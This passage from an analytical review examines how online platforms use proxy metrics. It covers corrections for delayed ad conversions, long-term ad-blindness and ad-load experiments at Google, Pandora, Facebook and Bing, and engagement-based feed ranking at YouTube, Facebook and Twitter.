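These percentages exaggerate the differences. On the Criteo data, the whole gap is between AUCs of 0.8353 and 0.8426, so even perfect labels would improve the ranking only slightly. Delays have a greater effect on the size of the predicted probabilities, which matters for bidding.

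TWICE starts from a simple identity:

**conversion rate so far = final conversion rate × share of buyers who have bought by now**

In the running example, 10% times 33% gives 3.3%. One hour after each click, the algorithm compares the provisional label with this product and adjusts only its estimate of the final rate, so recent clicks keep the model up to date. It uses purchases that arrive later to adjust only its estimate of the delays, which shows how much of the outcome is still missing.

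Changes in traffic can distort estimates of how long buyers wait after clicking. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the day they click and the other half exactly a week later. If the number of clicks doubles this week, today's purchases will include 100 from today's clicks for every 50 from last week's. Anyone who looked only at today's purchases would conclude that two-thirds of buyers buy the same day. TWICE corrects for this by using its predicted number of purchases from each earlier period's clicks. Without this correction, its AUC on the Criteo data fell from 0.8413 to 0.8397, about the same as that of MISS. TWICE's advantage over MISS was largest for purchases made 14 to 30 days after the click.

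Li, Sha and colleagues at the video platform Kuaishou then tested TWICE for eight days on 10% of the platform's live ad traffic. They calculated the results after the 30-day window had closed for every click. Revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. These gains are far smaller than Twitter's, but Kuaishou's existing system already used an improved form of FSIW, whereas Twitter compared its methods with no correction.

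Another approach avoids provisional labels altogether. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, divide the time after a click into windows and train a separate part of the model for each one. Each part predicts the chance of a purchase in its window, given that none has happened before, and trains only on clicks for which the outcome in that window is known. In the running example, the chances would be 3.3% for the first two days, 5.5% for days 2 to 10 and 1.5% for days 10 to 30. The overall conversion rate follows from the chance of getting through all three windows without a purchase:

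**1 − (0.967 × 0.945 × 0.985) ≈ 10%**

The part for the first two days can learn from clicks that are only two days old, but the part for the last window must wait a month for its negatives. Splitting a small number of purchases between windows leaves each part with little data. The model therefore also learns to predict a more common sign of engagement, much as site visits helped to find buyers in the display advertising study. The method matched FSIW and beat ESMM, which does not model delays, by 21.5% on a measure of prediction error. It is probably not the most accurate method available, since several others had already beaten FSIW in the TWICE comparison, though the two papers ran their tests differently.

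In the Taobao studies, Luo and colleagues predict *net conversions*, purchases without a refund, because a purchase is a poor outcome for a shop if the customer sends the item back. Late purchases make the provisional count too low, and late refunds make it too high. In a preliminary test, a model that predicted net conversions directly overestimated them by 24%. A model that predicted purchases and refunds separately, then multiplied the chance of a purchase by the chance of no refund, overestimated them by 4%. The full method corrects both predictions with weights similar to Twitter's, but adjusted for the estimated delays. It closed 81% of the gap for net conversions, compared with 64% for Twitter's weighted loss and 42% for waiting.

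Li, Zhang and colleagues predict the total value of purchases rather than their number. Among clicks that led to a purchase, about 40% of the seven-day total value arrived immediately, and just over 60% had arrived after a day. Their method first predicts whether the person will buy again. For likely repeat buyers, it raises the amount observed so far by an estimate of what is still to come, then corrects the model once the seven days are over. The method raised the AUC from 0.8165 to 0.8235, and the share of predictions within 20% of the true amount from 25.0% to 26.1%. An advertiser who bids by value would find a prediction of value more useful than a yes-or-no prediction, but most predictions were still off by more than 20%.

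### What these corrections cannot recover

Methods that estimate how many purchases are still to come require a known and reasonably stable pattern of delays. Suppose the final conversion rate stays at 10%, but buyers become more hesitant and the average delay grows from five days to ten. After two days, only 1.8% of clicks have converted. A model that still assumes a five-day average will treat this as 33% of the final rate, which it will therefore estimate at 5.5%. The campaign will appear to have lost almost half its buyers, and the system may cut its bids even though the final rate hasn't changed. The purchases that would correct the estimate arrive over the following weeks.

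Delays can change over time, differ between advertisers, are sometimes very long and often fit no standard mathematical distribution, according to *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021). Newer methods do not need delays to be exponential, and frequent updates help them adapt. But TWICE still assumes that delays within each group of similar clicks remain stable, which Li, Sha and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true of real traffic. Twitter's formula does not use delays, but it needs a steady flow of examples.

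Correcting for delay also leaves the target unchanged. If the firm counts purchases within 30 days, a perfect method will predict only those purchases. It would still choose Ad A in the subscription example, because the labels do not record how long customers stay. Even the study of sales value measures it for only seven days.

A much longer window would require older data. To learn how many of Ad B's customers make a fourth annual payment, the firm needs customers who signed up at least three years ago, and a new ad has none. The firm would have to assume that today's customers will behave like those of three years ago, as lenders do when defaults take years to appear. It could instead look for early behaviour that predicts the later outcome, for instance by learning from the partial listening data of people who have just discovered a podcast. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendations,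 treats this as a separate line of research from the correction of late yes-or-no labels. This approach requires evidence that the early behaviour predicts the outcome, which a model of delays cannot provide.

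## Search advertising: revenue today and users' attention later

A search engine earns money when people click on the ads that appear with its results. It can raise today's revenue by showing more ads, or by accepting worse ones from advertisers who pay well. But if users find those ads useless, they may learn to stop looking at ads, a habit researchers call *ads blindness*, and later revenue will fall. The opposite, *ads sightedness*, develops when good ads make people more willing to click. Revenue during a short test is the proxy objective for the real target, revenue over several years.

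Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break an ad-funded service's revenue into parts. Slightly simplified, their formula is

**revenue = visits × ads per visit × clicks per ad × price per click**

Showing more ads per visit can raise revenue immediately, but the number of visits, the click rate and the price per click may fall over the following months. Suppose 1,000 visitors see two ads each and click on 5% of them, at $1 a click. Revenue is $100. With a third ad per visit, the click rate drops to 4% because the extra ad is less relevant, but revenue still rises to $120. If users then learn to pay less attention to ads and the click rate falls to 3.2%, revenue drops to $96. A short test would show a 20% gain, even though the change eventually reduces revenue by 4%.

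### Why a longer test is not enough

Google's search ads team tried to solve this problem by running the A/B test for several months. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain why that didn't work in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The team kept each browser, identified by its cookie, in the same group throughout. On any given day, the difference between the groups then has two parts. The immediate effect, present from the first day, is how people respond to the ads in front of them. The learned effect comes from the ads they saw in earlier weeks.

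The immediate effect varies with the season and with every other update to the ad system. It is usually much larger than the learned effect, so even a small change in it can hide what users have learned. The invented figures below show the problem.

| Clicks per 100 ads | Month 1 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who always see few ads | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| People who see many ads today but usually see few | 9.0 | 8.7 |
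| People who see many ads every day | 8.9 | 8.2 |

An ordinary test compares only the top and bottom rows. The gap between them grows by 0.7, from 1.1 to 1.8, but only 0.4 of that is learning. The learned effect is the gap between the lower two rows, which grows from 0.1 to 0.5. The other 0.3 is a change in the immediate effect, which an ordinary test can't separate from learning.

Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to remove such changes with a statistical model. Too many things could alter the immediate effect, and it was hard to predict which would matter for a particular test. Because the learned effect was small, the estimate would also have depended heavily on the model's assumptions, and managers might not have trusted it for a major decision.

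### Two designs that isolate learning

Their first solution was to add a *post-period*, in which Google shows both groups the same ads after the test ends. The tested change no longer has an immediate effect, so if one group still clicks less, the reason must be what its members saw during the test. The researchers also compare the groups before the test to check that they started out alike. One drawback is that the result is available only after the test, which may have lasted for months. Another is that people may begin to unlearn their habits once the ads change back.

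The second design gives results while the test is running. Google shows the new version to an additional group, which it redraws at random every day from a large pool of browsers. Browsers in the pool get the usual ads on almost every other day, so the people in today's draw have the habits of ordinary users. Both groups see the new version today, but only one has been seeing it for weeks:

**learned effect on day t = click rate of the permanent group on day t − click rate of the group drawn for day t**

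In the table, this is the bottom row minus the middle row. A busy season or a system update affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels out. But the design needs a lot of users. LinkedIn's version had about a million members in each permanent group and a pool of about 50 million, each with a 0.42% chance of seeing the altered ads.

A service that enrols people in a test gradually can get more precise estimates from the same data. It can compare users on their tenth day with newcomers on their first, and repeat the comparison for each group that joined on a different date. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, average these comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulated tests, the margin of error was half that of Google's daily comparison.

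### Learning curves

Google followed ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level. Exponential curves fitted these movements reasonably well:

**learned effect after t days = L(1 − e^(−βt))**

*L* is the eventual effect and β is the speed of learning. The ten changes had different values of *L*, some positive and some negative, but a single β fitted all of them. This common speed lets researchers estimate the eventual effect before users have finished learning.

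If half of the learning takes place within 60 days, users have completed about 65% of it after 90 days, so a measured drop of 0.5 clicks per 100 ads at that point implies an eventual drop of about 0.8. If it takes 120 days to get halfway, the same measurement implies an eventual drop of about 1.2. The estimate therefore depends on how fast users learn, which is hard to judge from early data. Sigerson and colleagues note that in Google's experiments on phones, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

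### Predicting the effect from ad quality

Google couldn't run a three-month study for every proposed change, so it built a model to predict the learned effect from measurements available in a short test. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the learned effect depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, meaning how relevant each ad was and how good the page it linked to was. People learned to ignore ads when the ads were poor and to pay attention when they were good.

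The model had very little training data because each long study supplied only one example. Several studies had also tested similar changes, and the team had to account for this when validating the model. Otherwise, a model trained on one study and tested on a near-copy would have looked more accurate than it was. The team also preferred simple, interpretable models. The resulting model could predict the effects of many changes to which ads appeared, but the team found changes to the page's design much harder to model.

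Google could follow only browsers that kept their cookies for months, and colleagues asked whether the learned effects might be an artefact of that selection. Hohnhold and co-authors reply that an artefact would be unlikely to vary with the quality of the ads, as the learned effects did. People who delete their cookies may still learn at a different rate.

Google used the predictions in the overall score it used to judge ad experiments, replacing one proxy with a better one. A simple ad auction ranks each ad by the advertiser's bid times the probability of a click, which is the revenue the search engine can expect from showing it now. In 2011, Google also added an estimate of each ad's long-term effect to its auction, with more emphasis on whether people were satisfied after clicking. Under such a rule, an ad that earns 10 cents today but costs 3 cents in lost future clicks would rank below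 one that earns 8 cents and costs nothing later.

The learned effects were strong on phones, and over two years Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked at Google, say this was good for both users and the business. If so, Google had previously been showing far more ads than was best even for its own revenue.

LinkedIn's results were less dramatic. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads in the feed from three to nine items, with six as the usual setting, and kept the quality of the ads constant. When shown more ads, members gradually became less likely to click on each one, which reduced the extra revenue. But after three months the learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, and showing more ads generally still brought in more money. Daily visitors adapted faster than occasional ones. Most of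 the learned effects hadn't levelled off after three months, so the experiment may have been too short to show their full size.

### Pandora's 21-month experiment

Users who dislike ads can also leave, and this can take longer to show than a change in clicking. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners at the internet radio service Pandora from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. Pandora could not always fill every slot, and it changed the ads only in its mobile app, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

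In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2.1%. The effect had grown slowly and mostly stabilised only after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. Sigerson and colleagues say the effect more than doubled between the second month and the end of the first year. In *Personalized Versioning*, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023) report that listening again took more than a year to settle in a later set of Pandora experiments with over seven million users.

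Pandora would have missed most of the drop in listening if it had measured only how long people listened on the days they used the service. Shorter listening on those days accounted for 18% of the lost time. Another 42% came from people listening on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't listen at all in the final month. For every 1,000 listeners, one more ad per hour led to about 1.5 more paying subscribers, who heard no ads, and about 3.4 more people who stopped listening.

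The long test showed that the harm was larger than it first appeared, but it did not show that more ads lose money. The group with the heaviest advertising heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less in the final month, so it heard roughly a third more ads in total. Whether the extra ads were worth the lost listeners depends on ad prices and other figures, and the researchers could not publish that calculation under their agreement with Pandora.

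Goli and colleagues used the same data to see what happens when a company studies its existing records instead of running a long experiment. They took the control group, in which the number of ads varied for ordinary commercial reasons, and estimated how one more ad per hour affected listening time.

| Method | Estimated change in listening time |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
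| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for each age group and region | −11.5% |

The more elaborate methods did worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person can hear an ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and hears fewer per hour, so heavy listening lowers the ad rate, but in the comparison it looks as if fewer ads cause heavy listening. Judging by the records, more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them.

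### Facebook users with and without ads

Two experiments on Facebook seem to suggest that users hardly mind ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension on their desktop computers. After six weeks of observation, the extension began hiding ads for one group, which cut the number they saw by 82%. Over the next six weeks, these users spent only 6% more time on the site. The effect on a broader index of engagement was still very small after 19 weeks.

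For another group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced each one with an ad Facebook had chosen for somebody else. These users clicked on far fewer ads, and in the long run their time on the site fell by 13%. This drop was about twice as large as the increase from hiding most ads, which suggests that people care more about which ads they see than about how many. However, the sample was small, and in some groups almost half of the participants may have left by week 19.

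The other experiment is much larger. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users, known as a holdout group. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people from this group and from the rest of Facebook's users for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum that ranged from $5 to $100 in the United States. Some of the offers were real, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

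People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, but valued it about as highly. The median person would have given it up for $31.04 a month with ads and $31.95 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with ads lowering the value by up to $3.06. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that useful ads may make up for irritating ones. They also point out that ads may reduce time on Facebook by leading people to other websites, in which case the reduction would be weak evidence that the ads annoyed them.

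*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, compares Facebook users who see the usual number of ads with users who see almost none, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled the number. Its survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would miss anyone the ads had driven away. Slides on the study report that the two groups had been on the site for similar lengths of time, which makes a large difference in departures less likely. Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

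### When more ads bring people back

In one experiment, showing more ads in the centre of the results page increased use of a search engine. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied 3.3 million American users over two months. One group saw the usual page, and the other saw a page with some of the weaker ads moved from the centre to the side. The first group had 20% more ads in the centre and made 2.47% more searches.

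Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as higher satisfaction, but Sahni and Zhang measured how much people used the search engine, not how satisfied they were. People may also search more because the results are worse. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately showed less relevant results, users put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often, according to research cited by Sigerson and colleagues. Several findings make that explanation less likely here. People shown more prominent ads also made more separate visits, and they continued to search more after the experiment ended and both groups saw the same kind of page. The increase was larger among people who had previously used the search engine to look for a competitor and could presumably have switched easily.

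Sahni and Zhang think the ads supplied information that the ordinary results lacked. Search engines use links from other sites to judge quality, and new websites have few of these links, so a good new site may rank low and have to buy an ad to be seen. Consistent with this, the newest tenth of websites gained 10% more traffic from the more prominent ads. The effect on searching was also larger when the ordinary results were repetitive or had attracted few clicks in the past.

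### Why the results differ

The results for time spent are more similar than they look. Pandora's figure is for listening time, and the first Facebook figure is 6% divided by 82%.

| Experiment | Length of exposure | Time lost for each 1% increase in ads |
|---|---|---|
| Pandora | First month | 0.02% |
| Pandora | 21 months | 0.07% |
| Facebook, browser extension | 6 weeks | about 0.07% |
| Facebook, group without ads | Up to 9 years | about 0.09% |

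The comparison is rough, because the Facebook experiments removed most or all of the ads, while Pandora made smaller changes. This difference may also explain why the response took much longer at Pandora. Anyone would notice that nearly all the ads were gone, but listeners may need months to realise that a station has become slightly more annoying, and longer to change their habits. Pandora had also introduced the extra ads gradually over six weeks.

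Ad quality explains much of the remaining disagreement. Google found that people learned to avoid bad ads and use good ones, and Facebook users who got other people's ads reacted more strongly than those who got hardly any ads. Sahni and Zhang's result also fits, because the ads they studied were apparently more useful than the ordinary results they displaced. That may not have been true of the ads Google later removed from phones.

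The available alternatives probably matter as well. Pandora's listeners could switch to another music service or pay $4.99 a month to avoid ads. Facebook's users can't easily take their friends elsewhere, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little switching to its rivals X and Reddit. But people can ignore ads without having an alternative, so Facebook's users could have become blind to ads without spending any less time on the site. Neither Facebook experiment tested for that.

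Clicks per ad have the opposite weakness, because they don't count people who have left. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that adds ads between videos. They started from two weeks of real data on 41,768 users, then added an initial rise in clicks that fades and a lasting rise in departures. Among people still using the service, the ads raised clicks by 0.32 on average in the first week and by almost nothing in the long run, so the change looked harmless. When the researchers also counted the clicks lost to departures, the total effect over users' remaining time with the service was −0.70. They chose the number of departures themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how common such losses are. Pandora's experiment shows that they can happen, since 40% of the lost listening time came from people who had stopped listening altogether.

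## Social feeds and video: engagement and whether people come back

Social media and video sites choose nearly everything their users see, so the problem Google had with ads applies to the whole page. The sites' owners want to retain users, who bring in revenue for as long as they keep coming back. But a single post rarely determines whether someone stays, and the site has to choose the post long before it finds out whether the user stayed. Engineers therefore rank posts by engagement.

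### How a platform ranks posts

When someone opens the app, the platform has far more posts available than it can show. Models predict how likely this person is to click on each one, like it, comment on it and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

**score = w₁ × Pr(click) + w₂ × Pr(like) + w₃ × Pr(comment) + w₄ × expected watch time + …**

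*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's formula in April 2023 covered ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that many formulas also contain hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

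The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In this invented example, a click counts 1 and a like counts 2:

| Post | Click | Like | Comment | Score if a comment counts 10 | Score if a comment counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headline | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Friend's photo | 10% | 20% | 3% | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Angry political post | 10% | 1% | 6% | 0.72 | 1.32 |

A system that counted only clicks would rank the clickbait first. If a comment has a weight of 10, the friend's photo ranks first, and if it has a weight of 20, the angry post does.

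Platforms want the weights that maximise retention but have no agreed way to find them. Testing each set of weights takes a large, long experiment, so a platform can try only a few. Its existing records are plentiful but misleading, since someone who comments a lot may come back because they have a lot of free time. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 18 people, most of them from platforms, report as a rule of thumb that actions that take more effort or show more intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to be worth more for retention.

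*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that, on one platform, saving posts and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors of whether people kept returning. Heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading sign once the researchers accounted for how much each person had seen. The median return also came about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The study is observational, though, and people who already love a site probably save more, stay longer and return sooner anyway.

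A platform can pursue retention and engagement at once, at different levels. Company-wide goals might include the number of daily users, and teams might measure the effect of a year's changes against a holdout group. Teams use short tests to decide whether to launch a feature, and the ranking formula uses predictions about individual posts. Someone who says that a platform "maximises engagement" could be referring to any of these levels.

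Engagement is a useful proxy for retention. Several platforms have kept some users for months or years on feeds that show mostly the newest posts first, and those users spent less time there and came back less. In 2020, experiments with such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. In a similar Twitter group, started in 2016, users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. In an earlier Facebook test, time spent had dropped only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended. These comparisons somewhat overstate how useful engagement is, because the ordinary feeds also used other signals, including measures of quality.

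### YouTube's changing measures

YouTube's recommendation system has used a series of proxies. At the beginning of 2012, it chose suggested videos by the number of clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. YouTube's 2021 account of the system gives the example of a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights but keeps clicking on videos of other fans talking about the match. A system that counts clicks records six successes if the fan needs six clicks to find the highlights, but only one if the first video is the right one.

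YouTube switched to watch time that year. The system now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time spent on later videos. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube told video creators that watch time had risen immediately and kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as a long-term increase in retention, but the 2021 account they cite for this mentions only the drop in views. The rise in watch time is weak evidence of success, because the system had begun to maximise watch time.

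In 2012, YouTube treated more watch time as a sign that viewers were happier. Nine years later, YouTube acknowledged in its own account that not all watch time is equal, and the account's author described staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. Video makers had also started to adapt, some by making shorter videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others by making longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not work.

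The next measure was "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in a survey. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The system uses these predictions as a proxy for real answers, which are themselves a proxy for the video's value to the viewer. YouTube checks the predictions against answers kept out of the training data, but its account doesn't include their accuracy. At one platform in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, predicted and actual survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the answers.

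The wording of a survey question matters too. Participants said it was hard to get people to answer anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering one negative option and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Even an accurate survey has limits because, as YouTube points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, YouTube therefore adds judgments from human evaluators and uses another model to extend them to the rest of the site. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was introducing a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. Such measures also influenced how the company paid its staff.

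Facebook had similar trouble with clicks. Headlines that withheld the point of a story attracted many clicks, so the system showed them to more people and placed them higher. El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained this in *News Feed FYI* when the company began to demote such headlines. Comments and shares later caused problems too. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed.

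### Reversals at Facebook, YouTube and Bing

Facebook tested the value of its quality signals by removing some of them for a random group of users. The signals that made the most difference had demoted clickbait and "ad farms", low-quality sites that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, the group was more active by most measures, and its members saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, the group was less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and don't give the size of the drop.

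A very small loss of users could produce this pattern. Suppose that removing the signals makes everyone 0.4% more active but also causes an extra 0.05% of users to leave each month. The gain disappears after eight months, and after two years total activity is 0.8% lower than it would have been with the signals. If 90% of users normally remain from one month to the next, a test would need about 5.5 million people in each group to reliably detect one month's loss.

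YouTube had a similar experience when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". A 2017 book, quoting a YouTube manager, reports that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months and was higher than in a holdout group. YouTube said in 2021 that demoting such content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and didn't mention an initial drop. Both could be true if watch time fell by 0.5% and then rose to 0.5% above its old level. But the identical figures may also mean that one account gives the number for the wrong result.

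Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications most relevant to them. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Sigerson and colleagues, who cite the company's own description, give no figures for either effect. A plausible explanation is that each notification brings some people back that day, but people who get many useless ones learn to ignore the rest, as Google's users learned to ignore ads after seeing bad ones.

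The Bing experiment mentioned earlier is the best documented of the four. For 47 days in early 2011, Microsoft gave half of 2.2 million American users an older, less accurate ranking of search results. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, found that on the first day these users made 3.66 different searches per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group, and the difference stayed at about 1% for the first two weeks. Over the whole experiment, they used Bing on about 0.3% fewer days (4.500 compared with 4.515), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). They were no more likely to stop using Bing altogether.

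Most people in the test hardly noticed the change because the first three results usually stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked more closely at about 5,000 people who had made one of some 450 searches whose results had become much worse. These people started about 5% fewer sessions a day at first, and as many as 20% fewer at the worst point, than people in the control group who had made the same searches. The share of their searches that were just for a known website, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% to as much as 64%, so they seem to have trusted Bing only with easy tasks. The 20% figure warrants some caution because the researchers chose the group after the experiment and because it is the peak of a series that varied from day to day.

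The Bing result is a conflict between two measures, since searches per session went up while days of use went down. Sessions per user rose in the first three days before falling, but the rise was not statistically significant. A team that maximised searches would have been wrong from the start, and watching sessions instead would have shown it nothing conclusive for almost two weeks. The share of searches that led to a satisfactory click was a better early measure because it fell immediately.

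### Quality and engagement

The reversals at Facebook, YouTube and Bing all involved the quality of what people saw. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that more engaging content tends to be lower in quality. In an internal 2019 analysis, Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to rate as low quality on its own scale. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they didn't like them.

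In its 2021 account, YouTube disputed the claim that borderline videos are more engaging on its site. It said it had seen no evidence that they are on average, and that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views than others.

These relationships are hard to measure because platforms mostly have data on posts they chose to show. Suppose quality and engagement are unrelated, but a post appears only if the sum of its two scores is high enough. A post with low engagement will then appear only if its quality is high, and a low-quality post only if it is very engaging. As a result, quality and engagement will seem opposed among the posts people see. Workshop participants knew of this problem but still thought the evidence was often good enough to conclude that the conflict was real.

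### How common reversals are

The four cases don't show that reversals happen often, and most of the experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered them rare. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of them. Google also found that short-run effects usually have the same sign as long-run effects.

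Effects more often change in size over time. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Effects can also grow. Participants said that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If that effect follows the same kind of curve as Google users' learning about ads, a two-week test would measure only a little over a quarter of it.

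I would trust the experts on the typical experiment, since they have seen thousands of results that outsiders haven't. But most of them worked for platforms, which have an interest in believing that their short tests are good enough and can decide which results to publish. The Netflix comparison also covers only two months, while Facebook's reversal emerged sometime between one month and two years. And unlike Facebook, Netflix doesn't let users upload content, so they can't post clickbait there.

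Companies may also have found these reversals only because they were unusually patient. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's cut in notifications both looked like failures at first. A team that judged them after two or three weeks would probably have abandoned them without learning that they worked.

The two workshop papers disagree less than they seem to. They share four authors, and the later one lists the same four reversals as exceptions, along with reversals in Airbnb's pricing tests. Most of a platform's experiments probably have little to do with pricing or the quality of content. But a ranking formula determines the quality of what people see every time they open the app, so reversals can be a serious risk for a system that maximises engagement even if they are rare among experiments in general.

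### When people do what they don't want

A platform could avoid every case in which raising engagement lowers retention and still leave its users dissatisfied, because retention is the owner's goal. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

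Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having two parts. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. "System 2" thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as what the person really wants. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability *q*. While it is, an item is worth *v* on average. Each item also takes time that the person could have spent on something else worth *W*. With probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1 and the person carries on without thinking.

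A visit then has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the person would like to leave but keeps going until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing and still cost *W* each. Adding the two phases gives

**items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 decides not to visit at all. For example, let *q* be 0.9, *v* 1.5 and *W* 1, so that the person wants ten items per visit and gains 0.5 from each:

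| Chance that an item appeals to system 1 (*p*) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its posts harder to resist, visits get longer until the person suddenly quits. The platform could also have reached 14 items with posts that hold system 2's interest for longer, and the benefit would have been 7 instead of 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell them apart.

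Posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises by 0.4 × *p* in the example, the benefit peaks at 6, when *p* is 0.5 and the person views 11 items. But sessions keep getting longer, up to about 18.6 items, where the benefit is zero. In this case, a moderate increase in engagement helps the user, but maximising engagement removes the whole benefit.

The model also explains why retention can be a poor guide to what users want. People come back as long as a visit is worth more to them than the alternative, so retention looks the same whether the benefit is 5 or 0.1. The platform in the model is trying to make its users happy but misreads their behaviour, so the problem can arise without greed. But the model is theoretical, and these particular numbers don't come from data. It assumes that people can judge in advance how much a visit will be worth, and that their more thoughtful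 preferences are the ones that count.

Recent figures on X (formerly Twitter) are just as hard to interpret. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) describes an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to which the average time Americans spent on X rose by almost 40% from about July 2026. The number of active users was fairly stable for most of that time. The analyst considered the football World Cup, political events and faulty data as explanations. Even if the figures are right, they don't measure whether users are getting more of what they want.

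### Asking users what they want to see

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users about the tweets in their feeds. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

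On average, users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked list would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. Ranked political tweets were rated 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones, which lowers that figure to about 45%. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking considerably increased how much people used the site, so it had a much clearer effect on behaviour than on what people said they wanted.

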